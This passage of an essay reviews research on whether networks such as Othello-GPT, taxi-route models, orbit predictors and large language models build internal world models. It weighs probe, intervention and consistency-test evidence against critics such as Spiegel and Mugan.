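The complaint about ease of use seems to apply more to how the network computes the board than to the board itself, since a weighted sum is about the easiest way to look up a square. The 10-by-10 board is also a harsh test, because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and would fail however it worked internally. But a person who knows Othello could play on the larger board at once, and Mitchell is right that the probe results give no evidence that the network has learned the rules in a form that would transfer like this.

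### Two routes to the same position

A network that tracks the board should treat two games alike once they reach the same position, whatever the order of the moves. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test that uses only the network's predictions, without a probe.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes a stricter test than checking whether the next move is legal. It gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it doesn't keep track of the board. Two positions may differ only in which moves are legal many turns later, so a test has to look at long continuations.

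The researchers' compression test uses two move sequences that lead to the same position. The model generates 30 continuations after the first sequence, and the researchers check whether it also gives every move in each continuation a probability above 1% after the second. The pair fails if any continuation falls short. For the distinction test, they use sequences that lead to different positions and look at continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

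They applied both tests to the two Othello models from Li's experiment and to networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A perfect score on either test is 1.

| Model | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship model | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, synthetic model | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
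| Taxi, shortest routes with varied traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The taxi networks did very well on ordinary tests. Nearly all the next turns they predicted were possible, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with other possible turns, only 69% of its routes remained valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 8% did. Evidently, a network can encode its location in a form that a probe can read and still not use it consistently.

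In the paper's Othello tests, the championship model failed and the synthetic model passed almost perfectly. This difference is easy to miss when people cite the paper as evidence against Othello-GPT, but it matters because the linear probes, the vector edits and the bag of heuristics all concern the synthetic model.

The championship model's zero is also weaker evidence against it than it seems. Each pair gives the model 30 long continuations in which to make a mistake. It also learned from people who avoid bad moves, so it can easily give a legal move a probability below 1%. In a separate test with detours, where random legal moves replaced a tenth of the model's choices, only 5% of its games stayed legal. That is a poor result, but Li had already found that the model's top-ranked move was illegal about one time in twenty. At that rate, only about 5% of 60-move games would be free of illegal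 moves anyway. Without detours, the model did complete its games legally, presumably because it kept to familiar openings and replies. With the same detours, the synthetic model completed 97% of its games.

The difference between the two Othello models is harder to explain because their training data differed in both amount and kind. The championship model had about 140,000 human games, and the other had 20 million random ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) give some idea of how much the amount matters in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, where they trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on different numbers of games. With 200,000 random games, the models they trained from scratch still chose illegal moves 14% to 21% of the time, and only the full set brought this below 0.1%. A model trained on only 140,000 random games would probably have failed too. The taxi results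 suggest that the kind of data also matters. Training on about ten times as many shortest routes, with traffic varied, did not help, but training on random routes helped a great deal, because random data leads a network to unusual positions where patterns from ordinary play are of little use.

### Local rules that produce a board

Researchers found the bag of heuristics in the synthetic model, the same network that treats different move sequences alike when they lead to the same position. These findings are compatible if the local rules are how the network computes the board and then uses it, rather than an alternative to tracking the board.

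Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether particular squares are mine, yours or empty. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a line of discs that makes a particular move legal. The trees did about as well when given the board that probes read from the network instead of the true board. So these neurons apply local rules, but the natural inputs to those rules are the squares of a board that the earlier layers appear to have built.

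Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons that respond to one line, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that line made the move legal, and in 8% of positions where a different line did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their decision trees describe, but in most cases something else kept the probability from falling that far. They conclude that the network combines rule-like parts with more distributed ones. Nanda and colleagues had found a likely candidate for a distributed part, a linear record of which discs the latest move has flipped. Editing that record also changes the predictions.

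The line detectors don't seem to be evidence that Othello-GPT fails to track the board. Othello's rule about trapping discs applies to 1,036 lines on an 8-by-8 board, counting every starting square, direction and length. A programmer would check them in turn with a short loop, but a network that has to check them all at once needs something like a separate detector for each. The 2024 post reports that neurons in three layers together recognised about three quarters of the lines almost perfectly. These neurons apply the game's actual rule, case by case. The neuron for A4 is different, because it estimates flips and can be wrong. The heuristics account is stronger evidence against Othello-GPT calculating the board exactly than against it representing the board at all.

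Cao and colleagues found that the probability of illegal moves rose during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58, which is consistent with this picture. A program that updated the board exactly would be equally reliable throughout the game, whereas approximate rules would produce more errors as the number of flips grew. Nanda's probes also became less accurate towards the end. However, when Cao and colleagues fed the network illegal moves, linear probes could detect from its activations that a move was illegal and which rule it broke, so the rules affect the network's activations as well as its choice of next move.

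Yuan and Søgaard claim that their seven models give considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. They took the final-layer activations of pairs of models, found the mapping that best aligned them, and reported similarities between 69% and 97%, but they didn't probe for the board. The compared models were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games chose illegal moves more than a quarter of the time. Two models might well resemble each other because they learned the same surface statistics. Yuan and Søgaard also report that predicting two moves at once was much harder than predicting one, with error rates of about 3% to 6% even after training on all the random games. That counts a little against calling these models simulatable in Mitchell's sense.

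*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) offers a better argument for abstraction. It trained single networks on two versions of the game at once. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs flip. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player may move next to any disc of their own. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as that game's own probe, which suggests that the network did not keep a separate board for each game.

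Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a copy with the same rules but scrambled tokens, so that the token for one square stood for another. A single rotation of the activations turned one game's representation into the other's. When they fed the network an ordinary game and applied the rotation at almost any layer, it predicted the right moves for the scrambled game. Correlations tied to particular tokens would not carry over between the games, so the network had learned a board that did not depend on which token stood for which square. However, it was trained on 20 million games of each kind, so this did not test whether it could learn the scrambled version from a few examples.

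How general the rules are is still in dispute. A person who understands why playing A4 flips B4 can apply the same rule to every other line on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned each line separately. If so, it should do worse where a pattern seldom appeared in training, even if it handles the same pattern perfectly elsewhere on the board. The 2024 post proposes looking for such failures in the rare cases where the network's top-ranked move is illegal.

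## Whether the result carries over to language and the physical world

Li claimed only that a small network had an internal representation of the board and used it. Andrew Ng went further in his newsletter letter *Does AI Understand the World?* (2023), writing that models trained on human text also build world models and to some extent understand the world. He granted that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, so he considered the question philosophical. His evidence from language was that a model trained further to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

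Correlations among English words don't carry over to French by themselves, so the network presumably represents what an English instruction and its French translation have in common. But that might be a relation among words rather than a model of what the words describe. Extending the Othello result to language also needs a separate argument, because a move list differs from ordinary text in ways that might matter.

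Jonathan Mugan (2023) described one such difference in his Gradient essay *Grounding Large Language Models in a Cognitive Foundation*. He thought large language models do seem to learn implicit mental models, because at some point modeling what is going on becomes the most efficient way to predict text, but he expected those models to be weak. A network learning chess or Go receives the whole position. In poker some cards are hidden, but an algorithm can work out which hands are possible and give each a probability. A language model receives only words, and as Saba had also complained, these leave out what a listener can infer, such as that pushing a table also moves the things on it.

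Mugan therefore wanted to train models on simple, concrete situations before training them on internet text, and to give them a physics simulator as a tool. When such a system read "the table is on the table", it would build a scene with one table on top of another, push the lower one, and see what happens.

Othello-GPT falls between Mugan's cases. It never sees the position, but the moves it does see are enough to work the position out exactly.

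### Spiegel's objections

In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), also in The Gradient, Brown University doctoral student Benjamin Spiegel argued that Othello moves provably determine the board, but that we have no reason to think a description in words determines the physical world. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a multimodal model handles images or actions as well as text.) Li had already conceded much of this when he called Othello a special case.

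The point is correct, but it rules out only a complete picture of the world. People's senses don't give them a complete picture either. A predictor can assign probabilities to the possibilities that the text leaves open, as Mugan's poker algorithm does with hidden cards. For example, "She put the cup down" doesn't specify the cup's colour, but the cup is very likely on a surface.

Spiegel's next objection is that Othello is a game of symbols and does not depend on physical discs. Two people can play it with pen and paper, whereas sweeping a floor requires physical action. Part of this contrast is only that a language model cannot move a broom. The more serious problem is that sweeping takes knowledge people seldom put into words, such as how hard to press the broom, so next-token training does little to teach it to a network.

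He also argues that this training keeps only what helps predict the next token, so the network will probably learn something easier than a world model if that predicts well enough. His evidence is the bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT. He cites the rule about B4 being empty as one that fails in some games, but that rule is exact. The neuron that estimates which discs A4 has flipped would have been a better example.

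### The fridge and the apple

Spiegel suspects that language models' apparent grasp of meaning is really very detailed syntax. "The fridge is in the apple" is grammatical, since any noun phrase can stand on either side of "is in". People reject it because they know fridges are bigger than apples. But a system that had never perceived anything could reject it too, if it had a separate grammatical category for each noun and a rule that allowed "the apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. It would need a rule for every acceptable combination. Spiegel thinks a system could learn all these rules from a massive body of text and still not grasp what the sentences mean.

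He gives no numbers, but a rough calculation counts against his argument. With 10,000 nouns, there are about 100 million ordered pairs to memorise, which takes about 100 million bits at one bit per pair. Recording a 14-bit size for each noun takes only 140,000 bits, roughly 700 times less, plus one rule for comparing sizes.

The sizes are also easier to learn from incomplete text. Most of the 100 million pairs will never appear in a sentence, so a table learned from text would have no entry for them. With sizes, a sentence about one pair also gives information about many others. If apples fit in lunchboxes and lunchboxes fit in fridges, then apples fit in fridges. So if training favours whatever is easiest to learn, it may favour a model of size.

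Size alone doesn't determine what fits in what, because a brick is bigger than a grape but has no room inside. Storing a few more numbers per noun would still take far less space than storing the table. A network might also use something cruder, such as a hundred groups of nouns and a rule for each pair of groups. But those rules would work only if each group contained things of similar size, so the groups would amount to a coarse scale of size.

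The calculation concerns how much a network has to store, but training doesn't always find the shortest solution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Nanda and others trained a small network on addition modulo 113. Only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts, so 55 + 71 gives 13. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network saw 30% of them. At first it memorised those sums and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

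The researchers found that the model had learned to treat each number as a rotation. The number *a* becomes *a*/113 of a full turn, and two rotations in a row give the sum, which wraps around at 113 because that is a full turn. The model learned this only when training also penalised large internal numbers, which favours simpler solutions.

Memorising was therefore easier at first, as Spiegel would expect, and the general rule replaced it later under some pressure towards simplicity. Large language models don't always learn a general rule. Nikankin and others reported in 2025 that models do ordinary arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, neither recalling memorised sums nor following a general procedure. Freeborn (2026) discusses both results in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* and calls this a partial understanding, because the heuristics capture real patterns that don't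 fully generalise.

### Inside general language models

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a world model in Llama-2, a general language model from 2023. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, their linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures and events, from the network's activations across many different prompts. The network may well have learned this from correlations, since texts tend to mention neighbouring cities together. It would still have learned a map, which suggests that surface statistics and world models are less opposed than Li's title implies. But recovering a map from activations doesn't show that the network uses it, and a city's location is fixed, unlike the colour of a square on an Othello board, which can change during a game.

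Experiments with stories about false beliefs are a closer parallel to Othello. In a typical story, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. Zhu and others (2024) gave such stories to two models with about 7 billion parameters. Probes could read both where things really were and where the character thought they were. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks not used to train the probes. Bortoletto and others then found that the representations of characters' beliefs shifted with changes in the prompt that should make no difference.

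Researchers have also intervened on larger models. In 2025, Lindsey and others studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. By the end of the first line, the model already had active features for possible rhyme words (features are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable). When the researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted a different one, the second line changed. This is good evidence that the model represents how a line will end before writing it, though it is representing upcoming text rather than a physical situation.

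Work on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 found a feature for a physical object, the Golden Gate Bridge, that activated for descriptions in different languages and for pictures. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This result is much blunter than Li's, in which editing one disc in Othello-GPT changed the moves it predicted as legal in just the way the rules require. Forcing the bridge feature made the model keep returning to the bridge. Wu notes that an effect outside the normal range of activation doesn't by itself establish every inference about the bridge.

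None of this settles whether words can acquire meaning from text alone, the problem behind Bender and Koller's octopus, which had never connected "stick" with any object. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022) suggests that a model may need only a few examples to connect words with what they refer to, once it has learned from text how the words relate to each other. They gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north" in a grid drawn with text characters. The model then handled direction words that weren't in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction.

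An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets similar feedback on its use of "delete". But as *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, this feedback arrives mostly as more text and changes the model's weights only if developers use it in later training.

### Planets, pictures and Spiegel's forecast

A test involving the physical world came from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which under Newton's law is

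*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A network that had worked out Newton's mechanics should find this easy, but its predictions were poor. The researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions on five sets of solar systems, and got five different ones. Three didn't include distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

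Such a search returns some formula for almost any set of predictions, so the odd formulas probably reflect bad predictions rather than laws the network had learned. The failure is still striking, given how well the network predicted orbits.

Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They trained networks further on small artificial tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and checked whether two move sequences that led to the same board got the same answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer, the type of network Li used, scored 0.70, no better than one that had never been trained on Othello. The networks also tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks often recover only enough of the board to work out legal moves. But they tested different networks from Li's, and the top-ranked moves of these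 networks were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Li's synthetic model. Their test also measures whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task, which Li did not test.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit failure partly to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates only roughly, with an *R*² of 0.86, and a network can't compute distances without good positions.

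Liu and colleagues gave their networks plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Under Newton's laws two are enough, because for a short time step Δ*t*

*r*(next) ≈ 2*r*(now) − *r*(previous) + *a*(now) · Δ*t*²

where *r* is now the planet's position and *a* its acceleration, which depends only on where it is. With two positions, probes read the force from the network almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.999) and the shape of the orbit less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions it was the other way round. The network had apparently fitted an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did, and continued the curve.

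This evidence comes from probes alone. Liu and colleagues did not change the forces inside the network or repeat the test of learning a new task. But their result weakens any claim that next-token networks in general cannot find Newton's laws. It also partly supports Spiegel, because the networks with longer context predicted better. Training that rewards only prediction would then lead to Kepler's ellipse rather than Newton's force, even though only the force explains why planets move as they do. However, an ellipse is hardly a surface statistic. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) that his team was asking only whether models have made the leap to world models so far, not whether they can.

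Mugan and Spiegel both hold that text is not enough, but they disagree about adding images. Mugan called it a step in the right direction, while Spiegel objects to training separate parts for text, images and actions and then joining them. In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by training a model, VISOTHELLO, on Othello move lists together with pictures of the board. The pictures improved its performance and made it more robust to irrelevant changes in the input, and different kinds of network came to represent the game more similarly. Since the moves already determine the board, the pictures presumably helped by making the game easier to learn, not by supplying missing facts. Images added to ordinary text could also supply facts that the text leaves out.

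Spiegel predicted that joining modalities together is sure to fail "in the near term" to produce human-level AI that can, for example, reason about movement, plan motions and coordinate socially. He gave no date or criterion for success. Even complete success at unfamiliar abstract puzzles would not refute this prediction, because such puzzles belong to what he calls the land of symbols. It would count against his further claim that models become less able to learn from the examples in a prompt as tasks get further from the training data. Testing the prediction itself would require robots. If a multimodal model could repair cars and prepare food in unfamiliar places, Spiegel would be wrong about what this approach can do, but he could still be right about what the model represents internally. He leaves open whether the necessary grasp of the world is an explicit model or learned estimates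 of how good each situation is.

We can therefore learn little about mechanism from a single score, as the orbit network shows, but we can learn more by comparing scores. McCoy and others found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A system that only applied the decoding rule would do equally well on both, so GPT-4 was also relying on which sentences are common. Later models trained to reason step by step do much better on such tasks, but they still do better when the answer is a likely sentence.

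### From having a world model to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three kinds: having a concept, knowing the state of the world, and grasping a principle that unifies many facts. They argue that Othello-GPT has the second kind and that the network that learned modular addition has the third. Their evidence for Othello-GPT is the linear probes, the edits to the network's internal board, and their own finding that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie near each other. The edits are the strongest evidence, since Beckmann and Queloz admit that they did not check whether the network uses the spatial arrangement. They call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment because it has 64 squares and perfect information, while the wider world is open-ended and noisy.

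Wu uses a thought experiment to support the distinction between using a map and drawing one. Two systems have the same accurate map of six places and the same method of finding routes. Both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that the mapmaker never considered. Each then receives reports of which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different environment with the same six places. One system draws a new map while the other keeps using the old one, a difference that no number of questions about the first map could have revealed.

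This limits Ng's conclusion in the case of Othello-GPT but doesn't refute it. Othello-GPT understands the board if "understands" means that the network has an accurate model and applies it to new cases. The experiment doesn't show that the network can also form such a model of something new, which a stricter definition would require.

Freeborn also thinks that Othello-GPT understands the game in a deliberately thin sense, by which he means that it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. He doesn't extend this verdict to large language models. He argues that they raise two separate questions, first whether they understand language, and then whether understanding language gives them an understanding of the world. Ng's example of instructions in several languages bears mainly on the first question, and Spiegel's example of sweeping a floor bears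 mainly on the second.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what people mean by "world model".

| Whose definition | What counts as a world model | Does an Othello network have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Li | An understandable internal model of the process that produces the sequences | Yes |
| *Agentic Large Language Models*, weak sense | A probe can read the state of the world from the activations | Yes |
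| *Agentic Large Language Models*, strong sense | The model is also coherent, the network uses it, and it works in new situations | Yes, after enough random games |
| Mitchell | A compressed model of causes that one can run as a simulation | Doubtful |
| Vafa and colleagues (2025) | The network relies on the state of the world when it learns new tasks | Only weakly, in the networks they trained |
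| Spiegel | A model that predicts the next state of the physical world from earlier ones | No |

Li and Spiegel could agree about every experiment and still give opposite answers. Spiegel's definition is useful for asking whether a model could control a robot, but of little use for asking whether it keeps track of where Maxi's chocolate is.

Whether the result carries over also depends on how much of the world ordinary text covers, which is a question of fact that no definition settles. Random Othello games reach many kinds of positions, while people write only about what they find worth describing. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that networks trained on such text end up with a collection of partly inconsistent sketches instead of one full map. If that is right, a language model's world model should be most reliable on subjects that people have described often and from many angles,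 and least reliable on things that everyone knows but hardly anyone writes down.
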